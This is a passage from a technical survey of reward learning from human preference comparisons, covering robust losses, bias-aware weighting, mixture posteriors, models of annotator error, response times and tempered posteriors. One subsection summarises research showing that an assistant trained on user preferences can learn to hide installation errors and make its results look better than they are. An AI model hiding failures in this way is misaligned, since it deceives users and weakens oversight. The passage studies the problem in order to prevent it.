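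The loss that Fujisawa and colleagues trained with also differs from the exact density power loss. The exact loss includes a term for the choice that the person did not make, and their approximation, which they describe as coarse, uses only the recorded choice:

$$-(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma} + \gamma\, p^{1+\gamma}.$$

At their default of $\gamma = 2$, this is $-3p^2 + 2p^3$. The losses for the two possible labels then add up to $-1$, so the average loss for a pair equals $(2q-1)(-3p^2 + 2p^3)$ plus a constant. Whenever more than half of people choose A, the average loss keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1. For a pair that many people judge, random flips of fewer than half the labels do not change the majority, which helps to explain why the method tolerates so many flips. But a 55% majority and a 95% majority both push the reward gap towards infinity, so the gap does not reflect the size of the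 majority.

In the main experiment, a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward for 10,000 pairs of film-review texts, and the researchers flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels at random. GPT-2 Large earned a higher average reward when trained with Hölder-DPO than with any of the other methods, and the reward fell only slightly as the flip rate rose. In a test on multilingual dialogue, 40% of the labels were flipped and a GPT-4 model served as the judge. Hölder-DPO had a win rate of 63% with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 58% for DPO, and 65% with a 12-billion-parameter model, compared with 60% for DPO.

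Hölder-DPO also estimates the flip rate and flags the least probable labels. On the film reviews, the estimates were accurate up to a true rate of 20% and too low above it. At a true rate of 40%, the estimate was 24%, and 93% of the flagged labels were flipped. Raising $\gamma$ to 6 brought the estimate to 41% but lowered the share of flagged labels that were flipped to 83%. A designer with real data would not know the true rate and so could not tell which value of $\gamma$ to trust.

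On Anthropic HH, a public dataset of human comparisons, the estimated flip rate was about 25%. Removing the flagged comparisons improved every training method tested, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data.

### Why a shared bias gets through

Calling a label "flipped" implies that a correct label exists and that most annotators give it. Fujisawa and colleagues say explicitly that they treat the majority view in the training data as the truth and the minority's deviations as noise. In one comparison that their method removed from Anthropic HH, a user asks how to snort cocaine, both answers offer some help, and the annotator prefers the slightly less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues count this as a mislabel because the other answer is more helpful. But the annotator may have preferred the less informative answer because it is less harmful, as a developer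 would want.

A bias that most people share produces no surprising labels. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.3, but everyone's taste for length adds 0.5 to the log odds of choosing the long one. Then 55% of people choose the long answer. The Bradley-Terry model can fit this share perfectly, so log loss and both exact robust losses give the long answer a reward 0.2 higher than the short one. The approximate loss at $\gamma = 2$ does worse because it pushes the predicted probability of choosing the long answer from 55% to nearly 100%.

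A minority of mislabeled comparisons can also distort the reward if the errors all push it in the same direction. Luo and colleagues simulated comparisons in which label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, with average flip rates from 10% to 40%. They measured an angle of about 34 degrees between the fitted reward's weights and the true ones for DPO, and 32 to 34 degrees for six methods designed to cope with noisy labels, including their own. With correct labels, the angle was 9 degrees.

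Even with random flips, most of the improvement was in the scale of the reward, not its direction. The method reduced the overall error in the weights from 0.63 to 0.38 of the true length, but the angle fell only from 21.9 to 21.7 degrees. The direction improved substantially when flips affected only clear-cut comparisons, with the angle falling from 8.6 to 5.3 degrees, close to the 4.5 degrees achieved with correct labels.

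Some methods may still cope with a directional bias better than others. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels in Anthropic HH according to the answers' lengths to create a preference for shorter answers. Its method, which gives less weight to comparisons whose fitted gap is locally unstable, predicted preferences more accurately than other robust methods. However, the flips were added to existing labels, so the experiment does not measure any length bias that the original annotators shared.

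The limitation has a simple mathematical form in the model of Luo and colleagues, which gives each comparison its own reliability $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{recorded choice}) = w\,p + (1-w)(1-p).$$

A reliability of 1 means the label is right, 0 means it is reversed, and 1/2 means it is uninformative. Changing the sign of every reward and replacing every $w$ with $1-w$ leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, so we cannot tell from the choices alone whether the majority or the minority has its labels reversed. Luo and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by penalising low reliabilities and starting from an ordinary DPO fit.

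### Lowering β for comparisons that look biased

A learner can do better than trusting the majority if it has independent evidence about which choices are biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gets this evidence from a language model. The judge model reads the question, the two answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability $D_i$ that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The comparison's rationality coefficient is then

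$$\beta_i = \sigma\big(k\,(\theta - D_i)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ controls how sharply trust falls around it. In the larger experiment, $k$ was 30 and $\theta$ was 0.4. A choice with $D_i = 0.3$ then gets a coefficient of 0.95, and one with $D_i = 0.5$ gets 0.05, so the formula works almost like an on/off switch.

The researchers used two sets of questions, BRU and CogBias, designed to provoke cognitive biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29. They turned each question into a comparison between the correct answer and an answer typical of the bias. They generated the preference labels themselves instead of collecting them from people. Three labels preferred the biased answer for every one that preferred the correct answer. They trained a reward model on the labels, used it to train a language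 model, and counted how often the language model answered new questions correctly.

| | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or random β | about 1.7% | 9–10% |
| β set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

As the Bradley-Terry model predicts, every fixed β failed. Three quarters of the labels favour the biased answer, so it gets the higher reward at any fixed β, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to choose it nearly every time. The judge-based method also beat the original language model, which was not trained on the biased labels and scored 42.4% on CogBias. The judge-based method scored 82.7% with equal numbers of biased and correct labels, and 53.5% with five biased labels for each correct one.

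Having the judge assess the person's choice, and not just the question, made a difference. On BRU, a version that used only the probability that the question would provoke a bias scored 9.4%, no better than a fixed β. That version gives votes for either answer the same weight, so the biased answer still has the larger share after reweighting.

The paper says the system learned to avoid biases without privileged information about them, but this understates the help it had. The judge already had extensive knowledge of cognitive biases, and the researchers chose $k$ and $\theta$ using validation questions with known answers. On CogBias, they also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to correct a judge that tended to pick the wrong answer as the biased one. Scores improved more for the types of bias that the judge identified more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.84. They rose by more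 than 80 percentage points where the judge's accuracy was above 85%, and by at most 1 point where it was below 55%.

The researchers also added random errors to the judge's scores. Even when the judge's accuracy fell to 57%, the average benefit on pairs it got right was still larger than the average harm on pairs it got wrong. But the researchers computed only the coefficients and did not retrain the models. A benefit-to-harm ratio above 1 does not guarantee the right ranking, because incorrect labels initially outnumber correct ones three to one.

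A preference for long or agreeable answers would be a harder test than the sunk cost fallacy, because language models trained on human preferences may share that preference, and there is often no textbook answer to check the judge against.

### Where to put the weight

The judge's weight $\beta_i$ multiplies the reward gap $\Delta$ inside the choice model, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta_i \Delta)$. Raising the comparison's likelihood to the power $w_i$ would instead give $-w_i \log\sigma(\Delta)$. As with a single coefficient for the whole dataset, lowering $\beta_i$ makes the learner infer a larger reward gap from the same choice.

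If both answers look suspect and every vote gets a weight of 0.1, using the weight as a coefficient on the reward gap makes the best-fitting gap ten times as large, while using it as an exponent on the likelihood leaves the gap unchanged. With the coefficient, the comparisons that the designer trusts least would produce the largest rewards in the dataset.

Whether the weights are exponents or coefficients matters less when trusted votes oppose the suspect ones. If three suspect votes, each with a weight of 0.1, favor the biased answer and one trusted vote favors the correct answer, the correct answer leads by 1.2 with exponents and by 1.6 with coefficients. Either way, it wins if each suspect vote's weight is below a third.

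The next table shows how strongly a suspect label pulls on the reward gap under each method. The reliability of 0.55 in the last row makes the three pulls equal when the gap is zero.

| Fitted gap in favour of the recorded choice | −3 | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Coefficient of 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.043 |
| Reliability of 0.55 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.008 |

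A label with a low coefficient still has nearly its full influence on the fit when the gap is already 3 in its favour, which is why gaps can grow so large. An exponent avoids this, but a label that strongly contradicts the fit still has almost twice the influence it has at a gap of zero. The reliability model has neither problem, because it discounts a suspect label that strongly contradicts the fit as probably wrong.

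Luo and colleagues tested their method on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using about 20,000 comparisons. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped at random, the model's answers beat those of a baseline trained by DPO on the original labels 53%, 54% and 55% of the time. When DPO was trained on the flipped labels, its win rate against the same baseline fell from 46% to 35%. The method detected only about 30% of the flips and wrongly flagged 11–13% of the other labels. It takes its weights from the fit, so it is as vulnerable to common biases as the robust losses are. A designer could instead take the reliabilities from a judge.

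The cognitive bias experiments do not show whether the coefficient was a good choice. Most of the weights were probably close to 0 or 1, where the three methods nearly agree, and the language model chose between only two answers, so the size of the gap hardly mattered. With open-ended answers and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, inflated gaps could lead the model to change too much because of doubtful evidence. An exponent or a reliability is safer unless the designer believes the person chose more noisily.

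### Posteriors that settle on a mixture

Reweighting still leads to a single best-fitting reward, even when no single reward fits. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose a posterior that does not narrow to one value in that case. For comparisons and log loss, it is

$$\arg\min_q \left\{ -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\big[P(\text{choice}_i \mid r)\big] + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \right\},$$

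where $p$ is again the prior. A power posterior averages the log losses of individual rewards. This posterior averages the rewards' predictions first and then takes the log loss of the average. SafeBayes avoids that order of operations because bad rewards can predict well together, but a predictively oriented posterior seeks out such combinations.

McLatchie and colleagues prove that, for independent data and under some regularity conditions, the predictions of the posterior they study approach those of the best possible mixture of parameter values. If the model is right, these predictions are almost as good as a Gibbs posterior's. If some mixture predicts better than any single parameter value, they become strictly better than the Gibbs posterior's, and the posterior they study stays spread out however much data arrives.

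One of their simulations produces labels like those from a group of annotators with different priorities. Each point has two features, whose possible values form a square. The label is always 0 in one corner, always 1 in the opposite corner, and a coin flip elsewhere. The same pattern would arise if half the annotators always chose the more accurate answer and half always chose the shorter one. They would agree when one answer was both more accurate and shorter, and otherwise split evenly. With 1,000 points, the ordinary posterior settled on one compromise between the features and was overconfident in parts of the square. The predictively oriented posterior recovered the correct probabilities by dividing its weight between different rules.

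Robust losses don't solve this problem, because neither group's choices are outliers. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) reports the same limitation in a model of neutrons scattering off calcium. No parameter value fit all the measurements, and the ordinary posterior's 68% interval contained only half of them. The posterior from a loss designed to resist outliers was also overconfident, while the predictively oriented posterior gave a more realistic range.

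Their method also makes these posteriors easier to compute. It replaces the distribution over rewards with $m$ copies of the reward, $r_1, \dots, r_m$, and samples them from

$$\prod_{j=1}^{m} p(r_j)\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left\{ \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} P(\text{choice}_i \mid r_j) \right\}^{\alpha}.$$

This is also a power posterior, but the exponent $\alpha$ now applies to the likelihood of an equal mixture. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, and 16 copies gave good predictions in a study of crime in 85 French regions. The theory does not cover covariates, which comparisons always have because the probability of a choice depends on which pair the person sees.

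### What a mixture of rewards means when annotators differ

In the original three-answer example, a predictively oriented posterior could converge to the mixture of four rankings that matches every observed share. It would then put 60% of its weight on rewards that rank A above B, however many comparisons arrived. With an ordinary posterior, the weight on rewards that rank B above A approaches 100% as comparisons accumulate.

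The 60% is roughly the share of choices between A and B that a reward favouring A describes best, not the probability that A is better. If 60% of annotators want A and 40% want B, the figure usefully describes their disagreement and shows that no single reward represents everyone. A designer must still decide whether to follow the majority, find a compromise or build different systems for different people.

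In Xing's example, however, everyone has the same intended reward, and A is hard to tell apart from the other answers. The mixture still gives 40% of its weight to rewards that rank A last, a ranking that nobody holds. McLatchie and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in data on 5,988 golf putts. When they modelled the chance of success as a logistic function of distance, the posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks. They suggest there may be two groups of professional golfers, but a single group whose success does not follow a logistic curve might produce the same pattern.

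The mixture also does not remove a bias that everyone shares, because a single reward can fit the biased comparisons without the posterior spreading out.

With only one pair, the learner cannot tell disagreement from noise. A 60% share for A fits a single reward with a gap of 0.4, but it fits equally well a population in which 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B. The prior alone therefore determines which explanation is more probable. Repeated choices by the same people would separate the two, because in the divided population each person would make the same choice every time.

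## Modelling the human's errors directly

Weights and robust losses change how much each choice counts, but the learner still assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Another option is to replace that model with one that describes the errors people make. If the new model is right and the data determine its parameters, ordinary updating finds the intended reward and tempering is unnecessary.

### Estimating the rationality coefficient

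The smallest correction is to estimate β instead of assuming it is 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues did this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), using calibration questions for which the learner already knows the reward. If people pick the better option 70% of the time when the known difference in reward is 1, the estimate of β is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

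In the experiments, simulated people navigated grids in which the colour of each square determined its reward. The learner received five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions and used them to fit β. It then received five more on an unknown reward function and computed a posterior over 1,000 candidates. The feedback was demonstrations, comparisons or decisions about when to stop a robot. When the simulated people were very noisy, plans made with the fitted β were much better than those made with a default of 1, and almost as good as those made with the true β.

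Overestimating the coefficient did much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose one option is better by 2 and the person picks the other by mistake. The true reward gives that choice a probability of 12% with β = 1, but only about 0.005% with β = 5, so a single mistake then nearly rules out the true reward. Underestimating β mainly makes the learner slower to learn from correct choices. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. This is not true in general, because a reward with a larger gap in the same direction fits the choices better, although correct choices do always favour the true reward over one that ranks the options the other way.

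In the earlier example with a flat prior, lowering β did not change the learner's confidence, because the estimated rewards grew to compensate. Here the candidate rewards come from a fixed list, so they cannot grow. In the voting example with gaps of +1 and −1, a surplus of four votes makes the learner 98% sure at β = 1 and 73% sure at β = 0.25. Underestimating β works much like tempering when the size of the reward is fixed.

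Ghosal and colleagues also simulated demonstrators with systematic biases. Fitting β helped when demonstrators were short-sighted or cared mostly about the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. Even with a fitted β, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. The best β for short-sighted demonstrators was about the same for every reward function, so the calibrated value carried over to new rewards. It varied more for optimistic demonstrators, and when they were strongly optimistic, no reward function fitted their behaviour well. When demonstrators were extremely short-sighted, all the sampled reward functions fitted about equally well, so the learner could not identify the right one.

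In a study with seven real users, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference to learning from comparisons because the users answered nearly all of them correctly. The study therefore gives little evidence about comparisons of long, complicated answers, where people make more mistakes.

Later work estimates a separate coefficient for each annotator, without calibration questions. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the coefficient ranges from −1, for someone who systematically picks the worse option, to 1. If two people judge the same pairs and the first person's log odds are always twice the second's, the first person's coefficient must be twice as large. Only the overall scale is arbitrary, and the method fixes it by normalising the rewards.

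On a dataset in which 4,091 people compared faces to say who was older, the method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for the plain Bradley-Terry model. The gain may be small because the dataset's makers had already removed people who failed easy questions. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of annotators, the plain model got much worse while their method remained among the best. The method's advantage shrank in simulations with few comparisons, which left too little data to estimate each person's coefficient.

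*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) takes this further by giving every feature its own coefficient in every comparison. A coefficient of zero means the person ignored that feature. If a robot assumes that someone looked only at speed, it will not treat their choice as evidence about safety. The robot sets these coefficients before it asks the question, so the accuracy of its inference depends on how well it predicts what the person will notice. Another approach, described earlier, lowers β when a language model classifies a choice as biased.

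Estimating a coefficient for each person still does not remove a bias that everyone shares, such as a preference for long answers.

### Mistaken beliefs about what the AI did

People can only judge what they believe happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, add these beliefs to the choice model. If a person who sees observation $o$ gives probability $B(s \mid o)$ to each possible sequence of events $s$, and $G(s)$ is the total reward of that sequence, then

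$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s) - \sum_s B(s \mid o')\,G(s)\Big]\Big).$$

One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an untouched computer is worth 0 and a failed installation is worth −4, whether or not the message is visible. When no message appears, the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to have done nothing or to have hidden a failure. The user therefore values a run with no message at −2 and a run with an error message at −4. With β = 1, the user prefers the run with no message 88% of the time.

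The Bradley-Terry model fits these choices perfectly, but the learned reward is 2 higher for a hidden failure than for a visible one. An assistant trained on it would learn to hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove that when a policy trained this way is worse than the best one, it makes its results look better than they are, gives up some true reward to make a good impression, or does both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

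A learner that knows the user's beliefs can sometimes recover the correct rewards. Let $u$, $h$ and $f$ be the rewards of an untouched computer, a hidden failure and a visible failure. The user's choices then imply that $\frac{1}{2}u + \frac{1}{2}h - f = 2$. If the learner also knows that hidden and visible failures are equally bad, then $h = f$ and $u - f = 4$, which is correct. Without that knowledge, the choices are equally consistent with $u = f$ and $h = f + 4$, which would make a hidden failure the best outcome.

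Lang and colleagues find that the beliefs and the structure of the reward sometimes determine the answer, in which case a small error in the belief model does little harm. In the example, a learner that thinks the user suspects a hidden failure 60% of the time, instead of 50%, infers a gap of 5 instead of 4. They also find cases where different rewards fit the choices equally well, and the best policy for one can be arbitrarily bad under another.

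*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a person's beliefs in terms of features, because nobody can write down the probabilities a person assigns to every sequence of events. Each behaviour has a list of feature strengths, and its reward is the sum of those strengths weighted by how much the person likes each feature. The person's feedback depends on the strengths they believe are present. For example, if someone praises a robot hand because they think it is grasping a ball, when the hand is only in front of the ball, the learner should attribute the praise to grasping.

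The choices determine the reward if the believed features vary enough to cover every combination that can occur. This condition fails if, for example, annotators always take confident answers to be accurate, because believed confidence and believed accuracy then rise and fall together. The learner can learn how much people value the two combined, but not how much they value each.

Lang and Forré show that an inexact belief model is enough if it can represent every reward and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and does not test this.

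### Mistaken ideas of how the world works

A person may see everything that happened and still misjudge it because they misunderstand what actions lead to. Someone who thinks a safe path is dangerous will reject it, and the learner may conclude that the person dislikes the path itself.

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people. Participants learned how a grid world worked, then read instructions that changed their beliefs about it, and those changed beliefs affected their feedback. The effect appeared in comparisons, corrections to a path and decisions to switch the agent off. The trial is good evidence that the problem is real, but it does not show how often such misunderstandings affect the comparisons used to train language models.

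*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) uses a simulation to show that a learner can correct for this error. The simulated users had a scrambled idea of what each action did. A method that first learned the users' mistaken model of the world could recover the reward from their demonstrations, while standard methods could not.

### People who are still learning

Choices also change as people find out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who explores and gradually improves, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film.

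The first assumption is only that the viewer's average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks to zero. A learner can then find the best option by predicting that it is the viewer's latest choice. But there is a proof that no method can always recover the sizes of the rewards. A viewer who ends up watching only thrillers might like them slightly or much more than comedies.

The other model assumes that the viewer's choices stay noisy, with the probability of choosing each option proportional to $e^{\beta \hat R}$, where the estimate $\hat R$ gets closer to the true reward over time. The long-run choice frequencies then do reveal the differences in reward between options, but only if the learner knows β. With β = 1, someone who watches thrillers 60% of the time and comedies 30% of the time likes thrillers more by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The viewer's continuing mistakes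 are informative because their frequency depends on how much each option is worth.

### The same choices fit many explanations

All of these repairs rely on information beyond the choices because, as described earlier, any reward can explain the same choices if each pair may have its own default. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ are

$$\lambda_{ij} = d_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(R_i - R_j).$$

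Here $d_{ij}$ is the default and $\beta_{ij}$ measures how much attention the person pays to the difference. The next table gives three explanations of the original three-answer example, where the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C.

| Rewards of A, B and C | Coefficients for A–B, A–C and B–C | Defaults for A–B, A–C and B–C |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 2.0 | 0, 0, 0 |
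| 10, 1, 0 | 0.044, 0.040, 2.0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 1.8 |

In the first two rows there are no defaults, so the order must agree with the majorities. A learner that could rule out defaults would correctly rank A first, which the Bradley-Terry model fails to do, but it could not tell whether A is slightly or far better than B. If defaults are possible, as in the last row, even the order is unknown. More votes on the same pairs would not help, because all three rows predict the same votes.

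Shejole and colleagues' model has the same ambiguity as the reliability model described earlier, so the adversaries among the annotators can't be identified from the choices. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a broader result by Armstrong and Mindermann, that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward and how they act on it from behaviour alone.

Low attention makes each vote less informative, so the learner needs more votes even when β is known and there are no defaults. A better choice model can help it interpret the votes correctly, but can't add information to them. Xing proves that the number of votes needed to tell which of two answers is better grows roughly as $1/(\beta\Delta)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. For a gap of 1 and an error rate of at most 5%, the lower limit is 4 votes when β = 1 and about 325 when β = 0.1.

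### What response times add

Measurements other than choices can rule out some of these explanations. In the experiment with rotated bars, Xing compared how much information a single choice and its response time gave about the true gap. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

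The figure for choices is so low partly because the design made the better bar equally likely to be on either side. A single choice of the left bar therefore gives almost no information about how much the two bars differ. Repeated choices give more, but only about the product $\beta\Delta$.

Eye movements provided some evidence about defaults. For a given gap, each extra second of looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step in quality. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

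A standard model of decisions explains why response times help. In this model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches an upper or a lower boundary, which triggers a choice. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) puts the boundaries at $+\frac{1}{2}$ and $-\frac{1}{2}$ and sets the average rate of accumulation to the reward gap $\Delta$. If a share $p$ of people choose the first option, the evidence ends at $p - \frac{1}{2}$ on average. It must also end at $\Delta$ times the mean response time $\bar t$, so

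$$\Delta = \frac{p - \frac{1}{2}}{\bar t}.$$

The paper proves that a learner with only choices cannot adapt to every new person's reward, and that adding response times removes this obstacle.

Response times can also identify hurried answers. Suppose two groups both choose A 60% of the time, but one takes 16 times as long. If the boundaries can differ between groups, the model implies that the slow group waits for four times as much evidence and accumulates it at a quarter of the speed.

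The harder problem is a large difference that people barely notice. Xing suggests that response times could distinguish this from a near tie, but under the accumulation model they may not. Evidence for a merit accumulates slowly when the merit is hard to see, just as it does when the merit is small. A gap of 2 that people perceive at a tenth of its strength would produce the same choices and response times as a fully visible gap of 0.2. The bar experiment doesn't show whether response times can distinguish the two cases, because larger gaps there were also easier to see. A designer could distinguish them by giving some annotators expert help that makes the merit visible.

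Response times also depend on reading speed, interruptions and the length of the answers. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes a loss that keeps small errors in the response-time model from biasing the learned reward. Large errors, such as treating every long pause as careful thought, can still bias it.

### Training people to fit the model

Designers can also change how people choose so that their choices match the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a game in which a vehicle collects coins on its way to a goal. Under one choice model, people compare the rewards collected in two short clips, and under another, the regret model, they compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving. The two models can rank a pair of clips differently if the vehicle collects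 a coin in one clip but makes better progress towards the goal in the other.

Showing people the relevant score for each clip made their choices fit the intended model better and, in most cases, improved the learned rewards. A real designer could not do this, because computing the scores requires the true reward.

Training people to follow the assumed model is more practical. Of three groups of ten people, one was taught to judge clips by collected reward, one was taught to judge them by regret, and one received no special training. Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the intended model better. Training on regret also improved the learned rewards, but training on collected reward made them worse, so a better fit to the assumed model does not guarantee a better learned reward.

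In one test, people trained in one game and then judged clips from another. Training on collected reward still changed their choices, but training on regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret method was too tiring to learn alongside a new game. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects only in some settings.

In all of these experiments, the researchers told participants the intended reward, so the results do not show whether such training would change people's own values. The choice models in this study largely coincide for single answers from a language model, so the method is more relevant to long tasks with many steps.

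### Repair compared with tempering

A preference for length shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose 57.4% of 10,000 people prefer a long answer to a short one, which is a log odds of 0.3. Other evidence suggests that people give the long answer a bonus of about 0.4. The next table assumes β = 1 and a flat prior on the reward gap.

| Method | Estimated lead of the long answer | Standard deviation | Probability that the long answer is better |
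|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 0.30 | 0.02 | Almost 100% |
| Tempering with $\eta = 0.0016$ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 73% |
| Subtracting a bonus of exactly 0.4 | −0.10 | 0.02 | Almost 0% |
| Subtracting a bonus of 0.4, give or take 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 16% |

If the bonus is 0.4, the short answer is better. Both repaired learners favour it, while the tempered learner still favours the long one. But if the bonus is only 0.2, the long answer is better by 0.1, and the learner that subtracted exactly 0.4 is almost certain that the short one is better. Ordinary updating would have ranked the two correctly, so a repair can introduce an error, and more data makes the learner more confident in it.

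Treating the bonus as uncertain avoids much of this danger. If its standard deviation is $\tau$, the variance of the estimated gap is about $4/n + \tau^2$, which never falls below $\tau^2$ however many people vote. Tempering gives a variance of $4/(\eta n)$. The two are equal when

$$\eta = \frac{1}{1 + n\tau^2/4} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + n}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{4}{\tau^2},$$

which is the exponent in Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior. For one pair, coarsening is therefore equivalent to allowing for a bias of unknown direction. A repair adds knowledge of which way the bias points.

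When there are many pairs, correcting the choice model has another advantage over tempering. A length bonus cancels out when two answers are equally long, so a learner that models the bonus can give those votes full weight, whereas a single exponent discounts all votes equally.

To model an error directly, the designer must identify the right kind of error and have outside evidence about its size, such as calibration questions, expert judgments or a record of what annotators could see. Tempering requires only a rough idea of how much to trust the data, which the designer can estimate from the data themselves when labels are correlated. Tempering is therefore easier to apply when nobody knows what the error is, but it does not correct the wrong ranking.

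A partly correct repair often helps. When Hong and colleagues moved their assumed model of Lunar Lander players closer to real play, the reward error fell. Their guarantees are much weaker than this result. For a person who misunderstands how the world works, they bound the average divergence between the assumed and real behaviour by

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

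where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\Delta_P$ the largest error in the assumed transition probabilities. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the bound is 100 nats, too large to be useful.

More flexible repairs are also harder to check. A poor fit can show that the plain Bradley-Terry model is wrong, as it did in the cycle test on Chatbot Arena votes. A model with a free default for every pair fits any votes perfectly, so it can never fail such a test. A designer should therefore model only those errors they can measure with outside evidence, and test the repaired model on trusted judgments that were not used to fit it.

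The two methods work well together if the designer repairs the model first. In the length example, a bias of unknown direction with a standard deviation of 0.5 limits the crowd's votes to the weight of 16 comparisons. If a repair reduces that uncertainty to 0.1, the limit rises to 400. The designer can then set an exponent for problems that the repair does not cover, such as correlated labels, but should not also temper for the uncertainty about length, which the repaired model already includes. Trusted calibration answers should keep an exponent of 1, since tempering them would weaken the evidence that makes the repair possible.

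## Computing the posterior and acting on it

Once a designer has a choice model and an exponent, they must compute the posterior and decide how the system should use it. Exact sampling is practical for small models, but larger ones need approximations. Tempering widens the posterior, which matters only if some decision depends on that width.

### Sampling the posterior of a small model

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, with $\beta = 1$. Let $x_i$ be the first option's features minus the second's in comparison $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise. The weights $w$ have a normal prior with mean zero and covariance matrix $B$. De Heide and colleagues adapt a sampler for logistic regression that gives each comparison an auxiliary variable $\omega_i$ from the Pólya-Gamma distribution, a family of distributions over positive numbers. It alternates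 between two steps:

1. For each comparison, draw $\omega_i \sim \mathrm{PG}(\eta,\; x_i^{\top} w)$.
2. Draw $w \sim N(m, V)$, where $V = (X^{\top}\Omega X + B^{-1})^{-1}$ and $m = \eta\, V X^{\top}(y - \tfrac12)$.

The rows of $X$ are the feature differences, and $\Omega$ is the diagonal matrix of the $\omega_i$. The sampler works because the tempered likelihood of one comparison, with $\psi = x_i^{\top} w$, equals

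$$\frac{e^{\eta y_i \psi}}{(1+e^{\psi})^{\eta}} = 2^{-\eta}\, e^{\eta (y_i - 1/2)\psi} \int_0^\infty e^{-\omega \psi^2/2}\, \mathrm{PG}(\omega \mid \eta, 0)\, d\omega.$$

For a known $\omega$, the terms that involve $\psi$ are the exponential of a quadratic, so the distribution of the weights is exactly normal.

The exponent has to appear in both steps. If the code includes it in the formula for $m$ but leaves the auxiliary variables at $\mathrm{PG}(1, \cdot)$, the estimates will be wrong. For example, with $\eta = 0.5$, a flat prior and 75% of people choosing A, the estimated gap would be 0.51 instead of 1.10.

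When $n$ people judge the same pair, one draw from $\mathrm{PG}(\eta n, \cdot)$ can replace $n$ separate draws, but each step still requires factorising a matrix with one row per feature. De Heide and colleagues found their implementation slow and unable to handle high-dimensional data.

### Approximations for large models

The cheapest summary of the posterior is its peak. With prior covariance $\tau^2 I$, the most probable weights maximise

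$$\eta \sum_i \log P(\text{choice}_i \mid w) - \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

Dividing the log posterior by $\eta$ doesn't move its maximum, and it gives an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with a ridge penalty of $\frac{1}{2\eta\tau^2}\|w\|^2$, so lowering $\eta$ strengthens the penalty. With $\tau = 1$ and 75 of 100 people choosing A, the most probable reward gap is 1.04 at $\eta = 1$, 0.74 at $\eta = 0.1$ and 0.20 at $\eta = 0.01$.

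Many developers already train reward models with a penalty of this kind. If they keep the penalty fixed and lower $\eta$, they implicitly assume a wider prior, with $\tau^2$ proportional to $1/\eta$. The posterior's peak then does not move, and the variances in a normal approximation around it are multiplied by $1/\eta$, so a developer can temper an existing fit without retraining it.

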